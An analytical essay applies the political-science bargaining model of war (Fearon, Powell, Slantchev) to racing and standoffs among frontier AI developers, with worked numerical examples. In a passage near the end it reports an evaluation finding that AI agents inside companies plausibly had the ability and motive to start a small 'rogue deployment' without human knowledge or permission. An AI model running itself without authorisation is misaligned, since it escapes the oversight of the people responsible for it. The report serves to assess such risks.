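# Private information and commitment problems in races and standoffs among AI developers

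## Why developers who would all gain from a settlement may still race

Companies developing advanced AI compete to build it first, and many of their leaders think the competition is moving too fast for safety. A common limit on speed, or an agreed division of the gains, might leave them all better off than racing. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in war. When two states fight over a province, both suffer losses, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on the border the war would produce. Yet states still go to war. The bargaining model of war, developed to explain this, attributes the failure to agree to two main causes. Each side may know things about its own strength or intentions that the other does not (private information), or a side may have no way to bind itself to a bargain it will later want to break (a commitment problem).

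In July 2026, employees of AI companies described the same puzzle in a short statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026), which had 1,171 signatories by the end of the month. It says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, that capability might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". But it also says that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Some signatories had the authority to slow their own company down and had not used it. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit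 the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September.

Developers don't pause first because they would lose ground to their rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that every week of holding back lets rivals release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Today a one-month pause puts rivals about a month ahead. If a rival's AI systems did all of its research, she argued, that rival might gain several months of progress in the same month, and the gap would keep growing.

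This explains why no developer stops alone. It doesn't explain why there is no deal, since under a deal nobody stops alone.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, made the same point about war. Scholars had often said that states fight because no world government stops them, but Fearon asked how that keeps two states from signing an agreement that both prefer to fighting. He set aside two other explanations, that leaders are irrational and that leaders collect the benefits of a war while others bear its costs. The second fits AI companies well, because a disaster would hurt far more people than their shareholders. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use a game-theoretic model of two racing firms that count only their own lost profits in a disaster. They note that firms which cared about wider losses would find restraint easier to sustain. Some of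 what looks like a failed bargain may therefore be companies ignoring harm to other people. Fearon's model applies to the costs that developers do bear and would like to avoid.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for something worth 1. If they race, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Racing also reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, both greater than zero. On average, then, A gets p − cA from racing and B gets 1 − p − cB, which add up to 1 − cA − cB. Because this is less than 1, both do better than racing under any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is 0.5 and cA and cB are both 0.1, it runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

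The range is exactly as wide as the total cost of the race, and a change in p shifts the range without closing it. Even a developer that is nearly sure to win has no reason to race, because it can ask for nearly everything in a settlement and avoid the cost of racing.

The pie in a war is often territory, while the most obvious pie among developers is market position. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, from Homeland Security Newswire, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing for dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The pie could also be timing (who may release a new class of system first, and how long the others wait) or control of standards (whose safety tests and technical rules everyone else must follow). A share of 0.6 stands for any package that A values at 60% of outright victory.

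In a race among AI developers, to "fight" is to keep racing, which means buying more computing power than one would otherwise want, cutting testing short, outbidding rivals for researchers, and accepting a higher chance of losing control of a system. The algebra does not depend on weapons. Fearon noted that his argument parallels work on lawsuits, where two parties pay for a trial when they could have settled beforehand.

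The term cA measures the cost of racing relative to what A stands to gain from winning. A developer that cares little about winning therefore has a high cA even if it spends little on racing, while one that values winning almost without limit has a cA close to zero even if it spends heavily.

Fearon thought his assumptions mild, at least for states, but one of them looks less mild for start-ups. He assumes that both sides are neutral or averse to risk, so that half the prize for certain is at least as good as an even chance at all of it. A company whose investors are paying for a chance at dominance may prefer the gamble. Suppose each developer values a share x at only x squared, so that half the prize is worth a quarter of victory. At even odds and costs of 0.1, racing is worth 0.4 to each of them. No split gives both that much, so there is no bargaining range and their failure to settle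 is not a puzzle. How many developers are like this is an empirical question, but the calls for a common slowdown suggest that at least some leaders would take the certain share.

The prize must also be divisible. In principle, a side payment or a coin toss can divide even a prize that only one developer can hold. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because the difficulty is in binding the loser of the toss to accept the result.

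### Why the two sides may miss it

If the parties race even though a range exists, something must keep them from finding a point inside it or from staying there once they have found it. They may fail to find one because each is too optimistic about winning. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning the race at 0.8. With costs of 0.1, each wants at least 0.7 of the pie, and no division gives both that much. More generally, the range disappears whenever the two estimates of victory add up to more than 1 + cA + cB.

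How could two sensible developers both be so confident? Fearon borrows a principle from the economist John Harsanyi: rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one of them must know something that the other does not. (Or the world is simply too complicated, and two laboratories can stare at the same table of benchmark scores and come away with different forecasts. Fearon counts this as a limit on rationality, and he suspected that it may matter more than private information does.)

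Private information alone doesn't explain a race, because the parties could tell each other what they know. Both would gain from doing so, since a shared estimate would help them find the range of settlements they both prefer to racing. But each also wants a good deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and it may also have a reason to hide it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved in the previous decade, but they could do little with this knowledge in negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and the Japanese could not explain their plan of attack without ruining it.

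### A worked example

Suppose racing lowers each developer's payoff by 0.1, and A does not know whether B is weak or strong. A would win a race with probability 0.8 if B is weak and 0.5 if B is strong. B knows its own strength.

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning the race | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| What racing is worth to A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| What racing is worth to B | 0.1 | 0.4 |
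| Bargaining range (A's share) | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| If A demands 0.6 | B accepts | B accepts |
| If A demands 0.9 | B accepts | B races |

In either case, there are settlements that both sides prefer to racing. But the two ranges do not overlap, so no single settlement is one that both sides would prefer to racing whatever B really is.

In Fearon's simplest bargaining procedure, A names its share and B either takes the rest or races. If B is indifferent, it accepts. A demand of 0.6 is safe, because it leaves B with 0.4, which is as much as even a strong B would get on average by racing. A demand of 0.9 is a gamble that depends on q, the probability A assigns to B being weak. A weak B accepts and A gets 0.9, while a strong B races and A gets 0.4. A's average payoff is therefore 0.4 + 0.5q, which is more than the safe 0.6 when q is above 0.4. No other demand is worth making, because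 anything between 0.6 and 0.9 still makes a strong B race and takes less from a weak one.

If A thinks B is weak with probability 0.7, the bold demand gives A 0.75 on average and carries a 30% chance of a race. A knows that the race would destroy 0.2 of the pie, that B doesn't want it, and that a more generous offer would prevent it. A makes the demand anyway, which is rational given what it believes.

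A strong B cannot prevent the race just by saying that it is strong. If A believed the claim, A would ask for 0.6 and there would be no race, but a weak B would make the same claim, because 0.4 is much better for it than 0.1. A therefore has no reason to believe either. Fearon proved a general version of this for announcements that do not themselves affect either side's payoffs: unless A picks among its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of conflict does not change.

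### Strength and resolve

In the example, B's weakness is a lack of capability. But B could be as capable as A and still bargain less firmly, because its leaders fear the cost or danger of racing more than A's leaders do. A party's resolve is how much cost or risk it will bear before it concedes, and a rival may be as unsure of that resolve as of the party's capability.

Bargaining can still break down in this way when both developers know the odds are even, if A does not know whether B's cost of racing is 0.1 or 0.4. B accepts any demand up to 0.6 if its cost is low and up to 0.9 if its cost is high. If B refuses, A gets 0.4 from the race. These numbers are the same as before, so A faces the same gamble, with the same threshold and the same 30% chance of a race when q is 0.7. Fearon's example is July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate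 military measures against Serbia, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

What a third party could do depends on the kind of uncertainty. When only resolve is in doubt, the ranges in the example, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9, overlap, and an even split beats racing for A and for either kind of B. *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), states the general result that if everyone knows the balance of power, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to strength and every party will accept. This kind of breakdown happens because A sets the terms, and a better procedure would prevent it.

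When strength itself is in doubt, there may be no such compromise. In the first version, with q at 0.7, A would get 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.61 on average, if it skipped the bargaining and raced. A strong B will not let A have more than 0.6, so no single split satisfies everybody. A mediator might then try to give B more only when B is strong, but a weak B could lie to get the larger share. The mediator can remove that temptation by making a claim of strength risky. For example, a B that admits weakness might keep 0.25, while a B that claims strength has an even chance of a settlement that leaves it 0.4 and an even chance of a race. A weak B now gains nothing by lying, but a strong B ends up racing half the time. Baliga and Sjöström report that, in general, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the parties have private information about strength, even if they can sign binding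 treaties.

For AI developers, this makes evidence about capability more valuable than evidence about resolve, at least in theory. But Fearon points out that if rational leaders were often unsure of relative strength, they should sometimes conclude from an opponent's stubbornness that their own chances of winning are worse than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, though leaders regularly revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. Executives who watch a rival press ahead may likewise blame recklessness when the real reason is that the rival has a better system.

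Intentions can be private as well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts later games by Fearon and Powell to states competing for powerful AI. In its model, one state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the other's sovereignty, but the other does not. The first state therefore wants to show that it would hold back, whereas the usual problem is to show a willingness to fight.

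### Bargains that nobody can enforce

A deal can also fail when neither side has secrets. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can agree to leave each other alone, but with no sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can trust the other to keep it.

Suppose developers A and B are competing for a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning an open race and would bear a cost of 0.1, so racing is worth 0.4 to each. If whoever first breaks an agreed limit raises its own chance of winning to 0.65, cheating is worth 0.55. A settlement would have to give each developer at least 0.55 to keep it honest, which adds up to more than the whole prize. An even split would still be better for both than an open race, but it will not hold without someone to enforce it. Fearon's condition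 is that a bargain can enforce itself only if the advantage of moving first (here 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.3) is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of conflict (here 0.2). He doubted that first-mover advantages among states were commonly large enough to rule out every such bargain. More often, he thought, they narrow the range of possible bargains and make the other obstacles harder to overcome. An expected shift in power can undo a bargain in a similar way.

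Better information would not help the gunslingers, because they already know everything relevant. Similarly, a developer that publishes everything it has may remove the private information problem without solving the commitment problem, which can still prevent a settlement.

The two mechanisms also do not predict whether a race will happen. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war. Fearon granted a similar point, that uncertainty and the lack of an enforcer are always present in world politics and so can't by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. The same is true of developers, so the useful task is to find out which of the quantities (the costs, the odds, the first-mover advantage) make a race more or less likely in a given case.

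### Where the analogy with war is weakest

AI races involve more than the two sides in Fearon's model, which treats each side as a single decision-maker. The signatories of the July statement came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several other companies, and they said the pressure acts on countries too. If two developers settle while a third keeps racing, the third reduces what the other two have divided between them. Companies are also divided internally. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree about what they signed for. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

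AI development also differs from a war over a province in that the market grows as the systems improve, which can remove the reason for a settlement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's, so if both advance together, both earn more. Development has no direct cost, and the only drawback of racing is the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms do better by keeping pace with safety progress than by racing forever only if the effective hazard (roughly, the average danger of a perpetual race) is at least (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed. For example, if a year of full-speed progress by both firms raises profits by about 10%, and safety advances half as fast as capability could, the threshold is a hazard of about 5% a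 year. Below that threshold, both firms would rather race, and there is nothing to settle. Developers who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether a bargaining range exists. This dispute has no counterpart in Fearon's model, where fighting always harms both sides.

Finally, a war damages the prize, but an AI catastrophe may leave no winner to collect it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models a race between states, assigns both sides a value of zero in that event. Suppose that in the worked example any race also carries a 20% chance of a disaster that wipes out the whole pie, on top of the costs of 0.1, and that a settlement avoids it. The range against a weak B becomes 0.54 to 0.94, and against a strong B 0.3 to 0.7. The ranges now overlap, so any share for A between 0.54 and 0.7 is better than racing for both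 sides, whether B is weak or strong. The shared danger makes this compromise possible, but A may still demand more. The safe demand is now 0.7 and the bold one 0.94, and A does better with the bold one if it thinks B is weak with probability above 0.625. In the example that probability is 0.7, so the bold demand still brings A slightly more, about 0.75 on average, and the chance of a race is still 30%.

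These calculations all treat the race as a single random draw that ends the game. Real developers compete again with every release, and A's estimate of the probability that B is weak may soon change from 0.7.

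## How competition reveals relative strength

The calculations so far assume that the two sides make a single decision, either to settle or to race until one of them has won. But Wagner (2000) pointed out in *Bargaining and War* that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop while they could still go on fighting. An explanation of war must therefore include why the states had to fight before they could agree. Wagner's answer was that fighting is part of the bargaining. Both states learn about their chances from each battle, and they can make a deal once their estimates are close enough.

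Both sides would lose less by talking than by competing, but neither can trust what the other says. The political scientists Fey and Ramsay describe this problem as a common theme of the theory that war is failed bargaining. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes that theory as now the leading view in its field. Several models show how the two sides learn from battle to battle.

Each release by an AI developer can be treated as a battle. If developer B's new model performs better than developer A's latest, B has won that battle. A learns something about B from the result, which B could not have produced just by claiming to be strong.

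### Who learns what

In the simplest of these models, only one state makes offers, and it is the state that lacks information. In Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's model (2002), that state doesn't know its opponent's military strength. If the opponent rejects an offer, the two fight a battle that uses up both sides' limited resources, so fighting can change the balance of power as well as beliefs about it. Filson and Werner solved the model for a war of at most two battles. Robert Powell's model of bargaining while fighting (2004) keeps the balance of power fixed. Each round of fighting carries a set probability that one side or the other collapses, and the state making the offers is unsure either of its opponent's costs or of its opponent's chance of collapse. In both models, this state uses what economists call screening, in which it starts with a low offer that only a weak opponent would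 accept and offers more after a refusal.

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam (2004) modelled war without private information. Each battle moves one side a step closer to winning the war. The two states start with different opinions about who is likely to win battles, and both revise those opinions as they see the same results.

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, objected that these models leave out part of the negotiation. If only the uninformed side can make offers, the informed side can't use offers to show its strength. In Smith and Stam's model, states ignore what their opponents do at the negotiating table. Slantchev's model lets both sides make offers, and a battle follows every refusal.

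| Model | Who is unsure, and of what | What a round shows | When they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner | Both states, about their relative strength | A battle result | When their estimates are close enough for a deal |
| Filson and Werner | The state making offers, about its opponent's strength | A refusal and a battle result | When the offer satisfies the opponent it faces |
| Slantchev | One state, about its chance of winning each battle | Offers, refusals and a battle result | When the remaining doubt is not worth another round |
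| Powell (2004) | The state making offers, about its opponent's costs or chance of collapse | A refusal, and whether either side has collapsed | When the offer satisfies the opponent it faces |
| Smith and Stam | Both states, with different opinions about who wins battles | A battle result | When their opinions have come close enough |

### Results and refusals

In Slantchev's model, two states take turns proposing how to divide a benefit. If one rejects the other's proposal, they fight over a single military objective, and the winner moves a step closer to total victory. State 2 knows the probability that state 1 wins any given battle. State 1 knows only that this probability is low, medium or high, depending on whether its opponent is strong, moderately strong or weak.

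If state 1 also knew the probability, it would make an offer that state 2 accepted at once, and there would be no battle, even though chance would decide any battle they fought. Two developers that agree on the odds therefore don't need to race to see how it turns out, at least if they can trust each other to keep a deal.

State 1 learns about state 2's strength from battles regardless of what state 2 wants it to believe, because a weak state can imitate a strong one in negotiations but can't keep winning as often. Battle results are noisy, though, since weak armies sometimes win, so no series of results can completely rule out any type of opponent.

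An offer or a refusal can reveal relative strength in a single move. Suppose state 1 makes an offer that a weak opponent would accept and a stronger one would not. If state 2 refuses, state 1 can conclude that its opponent is not weak, unless the refusal is a bluff. Evidence from bargaining can also conflict with evidence from battle. If state 2 refuses confidently and then loses a battle, it looks weaker again. Slantchev concluded that bargaining behaviour is more informative than combat, which "may reveal less than the willingness of opponents to engage in it". He allowed that this result comes partly from his assumption that a state must always answer a rejected offer with a new one. Real states often refuse to talk during a war, possibly because talking would reveal too much.

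He derived his principle of convergence from this model. Two sides fight until fighting can no longer change their beliefs enough to matter, and then they settle. To settle, they only need to agree on how likely each outcome is. If both put the odds at 60 to 40, they can divide the benefit accordingly, so a state may stop fighting even if it doesn't expect to lose. A weak state may also start a war it doesn't expect to win, because it can gain from a short war followed by a settlement if the stronger state slightly overrates it. For the same reason, a developer with no hope of finishing first might compete hard for a few rounds if the leader isn't sure how far behind it is.

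Uncertainty helps weak states in this model and hurts strong ones. Weak states get better terms than they would if everyone knew their strength, because their opponent has to allow for the possibility that they are strong. Strong states have to hold out, and suffer losses, to show that they are not weak. Conflicts also last longer when the possible opponents differ more in strength. If a strong opponent would win only slightly more often than a weak one, a state gains little by delaying a settlement to find out which it faces.

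Slantchev's original proof contained an error. In the proposed equilibrium, state 1 opens with an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. A moderately strong opponent then makes an offer that state 1 accepts, while a strong one makes a demand that it knows state 1 will reject. State 1 finally offers enough to satisfy a strong opponent, so the war lasts at most two battles. When state 1 receives the moderately strong opponent's offer, it learns which type it faces, but the proof still used state 1's earlier, more pessimistic estimate. Slantchev (2006) corrected this in a note with the same title.

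In the corrected version, a moderately strong opponent that is patient enough prefers to hide by making the same impossible demand as a strong one and waiting for a better offer. In one numerical example, where state 1 holds six of ten objectives, hiding is worth 0.56 of the benefit to this opponent, while an honest offer is worth only 0.26. State 1 then learns nothing from the demand, but it still learns from the battle that follows. It starts with a 10% belief that its opponent is strong. It would win 15% of its battles against a strong opponent and 75% against a moderate one, so a victory lowers that belief to about 2% and a defeat raises it to about 27%. Even 27% is too low for state 1 to offer terms meant for a strong opponent, so it keeps making offers aimed at a moderate one.

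Slantchev maintained that his conclusions still hold after the correction, including the one about the negotiating table. But against a patient opponent, state 1 now has to learn from the battles and from how the opponent responds to its offers, because the opponent's demands no longer distinguish moderate opponents from strong ones. He also noted that more patient players delay longer, and that they settle once their beliefs are close enough, even if some private information remains.

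### Three wins in a row

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of developers A and B, in which A is 30% sure that B is strong and demands 0.9 of the prize. Once A is at least 60% sure, it does better to demand 0.6, which even a strong B accepts. Suppose that each model B releases outperforms A's latest with probability 0.7 if B is strong and 0.4 if B is weak.

By Bayes' rule, each win by B multiplies the odds that B is strong by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The odds start at 3 to 7, so A's probability that B is strong rises to about 43% after one win, 57% after two, and 70% after three. At 70%, A is past the threshold, so it lowers its demand and the standoff ends.

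A strong B wins its first three rounds only 34% of the time, so most strong developers would need more than three. A loss halves the odds that B is strong (0.3/0.6), which more than cancels a win. With one loss, B needs four wins to persuade A, and with three losses it needs six. A strong B needs between eight and nine releases on average, and there is a 22% chance that A is still unconvinced after nine. A weak B that kept releasing would also pass the threshold by luck about a fifth of the time.

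These figures assume that a weak B always refuses the demand for 0.9, as a strong B does. If a weak B sometimes accepted, refusal itself would be evidence of strength, and A would need fewer releases to reach 60%.

They also assume that the rounds are independent. But three releases may all come from one underlying model, or the same supply of chips may decide all three results. In the extreme case, the second and third wins add no evidence, and A should still be 43% sure, as it was after the first.

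The example also assumes that B's strength stays the same between rounds. Suppose instead that before each new release there is a 30% chance that B's strength is redrawn at the original odds of 3 to 7, because researchers have left or a new data centre has opened. Earlier results are then weaker evidence of B's current strength. Three wins leave A's estimate at 59.8%, just under the threshold, and it takes a fourth to end the standoff. If A can see that B is about to grow stronger, A may also doubt that B will keep to the terms later.

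The example's least realistic assumption is that A loses nothing by waiting. If A demands 0.9 at once, as a final offer, it gets 0.75 on average. If it knew which kind of B it faced, it would get 0.9 from a weak one and 0.6 from a strong one, or 0.81 on average. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.06 to A. If A loses more than 0.02 in each round, it loses more over three rounds than it could gain from perfect knowledge, so it should demand 0.9 at once. But if A really lost nothing by waiting, it would have no reason to stop at 60%, since it could learn more from another release. The example avoids this problem by having A apply the threshold for a final offer after every release.

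### When resolve is the secret

Releases help A much less if A already knows how capable B is and is unsure only how long B will keep competing. The usual model for this is the war of attrition. Two sides compete for a prize, and each bears a monthly cost until one concedes and the other takes the prize. Each knows its own monthly cost but not its rival's.

In this model, a developer should hold out for another month if the chance that its rival concedes that month, multiplied by the value of the prize, is at least the cost of holding out. If a month costs a tenth of the prize's value, that chance must be at least 10%. Developers with high costs give up first, so the longer a rival stays in, the lower its costs probably are.

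Suppose that each of two developers is either ordinary, losing a tenth of the prize for each month of the standoff, or determined, in which case it will never concede. If both are determined, the standoff never ends. Each is initially 30% sure that the other is determined. In the symmetric equilibrium, each must expect its rival to concede at a rate of about 10% a month. An ordinary developer would quit at once if it expected a lower rate, and would always wait a little longer if it expected a higher one. After three months without a concession, each is about 40% sure that the other is determined. That figure rises to 55% after six months and 100% after about twelve, because any ordinary developer would have conceded by then.

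Developers can learn about each other this way even if nobody releases anything. The evidence is how long a developer holds out. Benchmark scores add nothing to it, because a developer can lead every ranking and still be close to running out of money or nerve. But holding out is evidence only if it harms the developer. Slantchev made a similar point about war, where force persuades because only some opponents are willing to bear the losses it brings. A developer that makes a profit in every month it keeps racing gives up nothing by staying in, so its persistence reveals little about what it would sacrifice to win.

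### Conflicts that outlast the learning

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* argues that informational accounts explain long conflicts poorly. If conflict lasts only until the two sides have learned enough about each other, opponents who know each other well should not fight for many years. The paper cites Fearon's study of civil wars, which found that after a few years both sides of an insurgency usually have an accurate idea of the other's capabilities, tactics and resolve, yet many keep fighting.

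Powell gives figures for how common long wars are. D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam's data cover 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. Thirteen of them lasted at least three years, and six at least five. Fearon counted 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. So most wars between states were short enough that learning could plausibly have ended them, but most of the civil wars were too long. The figures don't test the theory directly, because they measure how long people fought and not what they believed, and a short war may also end because one side runs out of soldiers.

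Slantchev cites more direct evidence on the negotiations from Paul Pillar's 1983 study of how wars end. The study found that most wars end in a negotiated settlement short of military collapse. When the two sides bargained while fighting, their offers shifted with dramatic events on the battlefield, but their positions moved closer over time even without a decisive battle. Convergence predicts this pattern, but exhaustion could also have brought the positions together.

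AI companies have been releasing competing models for several years, so Powell's objection applies to them too. Perhaps their positions change so quickly that last year's results are no longer a good guide to their relative strength. If not, they should know fairly well by now how they compare, and something besides ignorance must be keeping them in the race.

Powell's second objection is that learning can cause conflict. Informational models usually assume that two sides that fully understood each other would always settle. In the 1930s, Britain and France didn't know how much would satisfy Germany, so they made it a series of growing concessions, much as a state does in a screening model. But as Britain learned more, it grew surer that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler, and it went to war. One could reply that Germany still misjudged Britain, which had given way over Czechoslovakia.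 Powell thought this a reasonable reading of 1939, but a much weaker explanation of Germany's all-out air offensive and invasion plans in summer 1940, when Britain's position was already clear.

A developer that has been offering to slow down might likewise learn from its rival's conduct that no limit is acceptable to both of them, and stop offering. This can't happen in the earlier example, because some settlement is better than racing whichever kind B turns out to be.

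In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) modelled war as a costly bargaining process between states with no private information, under assumptions that favour peace. He showed that wasteful fighting can still occur in equilibrium, which the informational account does not explain. A long race is therefore not in itself evidence that the developers are uncertain about each other.

Sometimes plenty of uncertainty remains, but battles do little to remove it. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel 2018) considers uncertainty about how much one side wants to conquer the other. With a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, this works exactly like uncertainty about who would win. But when the two sides bargain while fighting, they don't fully learn which kind of opponent they face. One of the article's cases is the period between the attacks of September 11 and the invasion of Afghanistan, when the United States tried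 to negotiate a settlement that would have kept the Taliban in power. The talks failed, and words alone could not remove the Taliban's doubts. Among developers, the corresponding question is how badly a rival wants to dominate the market. A cautious company and a ruthless one with the same researchers and computers could release equally good models, so rivals could not tell them apart by their releases.

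Smith and Stam's approach raises a different problem, because the two sides can disagree even when neither has private information. Suppose that B knows nothing more than A about its own strength but is more confident in its methods. B is 70% sure that it is strong, while A is 30% sure that B is strong. Both use the same probabilities to interpret the results. If B wins the first three rounds, A moves to 70% and B to 93%. But if B wins three of the first six and loses three, A ends up at 22% and B at 61%, a gap of 39 percentage points compared with 40 at the start. B's refusals don't narrow the gap either, because they show only that B is confident, which A already knew. Slantchev rejected this approach, arguing that players who begin with different beliefs and ignore each other's offers are not rational. But differing initial beliefs may be the more realistic assumption for research laboratories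 that have staked years of work on different technical methods.

A release also changes the balance of strength that it reveals. Older theories of war held that fighting makes agreement harder, because the winner of a battle raises its demands. In Slantchev's model, the terms do move in the winner's favour, but the two sides also come closer to agreeing on the odds. In the numerical example from his correction, state 1 can get 0.30 of the benefit from an opponent it knows to be strong when it holds five of the ten objectives, and 0.37 when it holds seven.

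For a developer, a successful release brings in revenue and investors and makes it easier to hire researchers, all of which help it build the next model. By the time A is ready to offer B 0.4 of the prize, B may therefore want more. But a release also helps rivals, who can test the model, copy the features that customers like, and sometimes train their own systems on its answers. In war, the winner of a battle doesn't usually give the loser this kind of access to its best weapon. So when B releases a model that is better than A's latest, A learns how strong B was when it finished that model, but still has to guess how much of B's lead is left.

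## What releases and benchmark scores tell a rival, and how rivals have reacted

In the example of developers A and B, A could always tell whether B's new model outperformed its own. Real developers have to judge this from imperfect evidence. They can buy access to a rival's model and run it, look up the model's scores on public tests, read the rival's price list, and study satellite photographs of its data centres. They want to know how strong the rival is today and how strong it will be in a year, but each of these signals measures something slightly different.

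### What an outsider can observe

A release is the most direct evidence of a developer's capability, because a developer can't sell a strong model that it doesn't have. It shows the least the developer could do on that date, but not the most it could do or when it reached that level. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data list OpenAI's model o3 as announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the index in March 2025 and held it for a few weeks, until o3's release. During those weeks, anyone who ranked the two companies by released models would have put Google ahead, although OpenAI had already announced the stronger system and shown an early version of it.

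| Signal | What a rival can learn | What the rival still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Release | What the developer could do by that date | What it has built since |
| Benchmark score | Performance on fixed tasks under particular settings | Performance on other work or under other settings |
| Independent evaluation | Performance in tests that the developer did not run | Anything the evaluator could not see or publish |
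| Price | What customers pay per unit of use | The developer's costs and profit margin |
| Revenue | How much customers want the product | How much of the demand comes from a better model |
| Data centres | How much computing power will soon be available | What the developer does with it, and how efficiently |

Rivals can easily see a developer's prices but have trouble interpreting them. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 at prices per token (a small unit of text) 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On one test of professional work, OpenAI put the new model's cost per task at less than a third of its predecessor's. If both figures are right, the new model used well under half as many tokens on that test, so a rival that looked only at the price list would have missed most of the improvement.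 A rival also can't tell from either figure what OpenAI spends to run the model, since a company can sell below cost to win customers.

Revenue shows how much customers value a product and how much money the developer will have for the next one, or for a long standoff. But a weaker model can outsell a stronger one if it comes with an office suite that millions of people already use. Private companies don't have to publish their accounts, so rivals often depend on leaks until a company lists its shares and has to disclose its finances.

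Data centres give rivals an unusually early signal because they are large and slow to build, and a rival can see a site going up months before any model runs there. But this evidence goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, so the record from six months ago is about 55% of today's.

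The computing power used to train a model is also a poor guide to how capable it is. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, which came out a month later. GPT-5 still scored higher on the index, with 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.1. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, but if they are roughly right, OpenAI got a better model from about an eighth of the computation. The difference must come from data and training methods, which don't show up in satellite images.

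### What stays inside the company

Rivals know least about internal models, which a developer has built and may be using but has not released. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician appears in Epoch AI's data with the label "Unreleased" and no index score.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined companies' internal models unusually closely for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and described how they used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work inside the companies. Where results were easy to check, as in rewriting existing software or finding security flaws, agents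 finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR also concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Internal models therefore pose some of the danger of a race before any customer uses them.

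The *Progress Report* describes the four companies together and does not rank them, so Google could learn from it that agents were doing serious engineering across the industry, but not whether Anthropic's agents were better than its own. The assessment covered February and March, but METR published it on 19 May. In between, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any earlier model.

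How much AI speeds up a developer's own research is even harder to see. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose two developers release models with the same score, but one has internal tools that make its research 50% faster, which the scores don't reveal. If the other developer's models improved at the rate Epoch found and this one's improved 50% faster, it would lead by 3.5 points after six months. That is about the margin by which Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The lead could be smaller, because experiments also need chips.

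### One model, several scores

Even a released model can score very differently on the same benchmark depending on the software used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each game to the model and returns the model's moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

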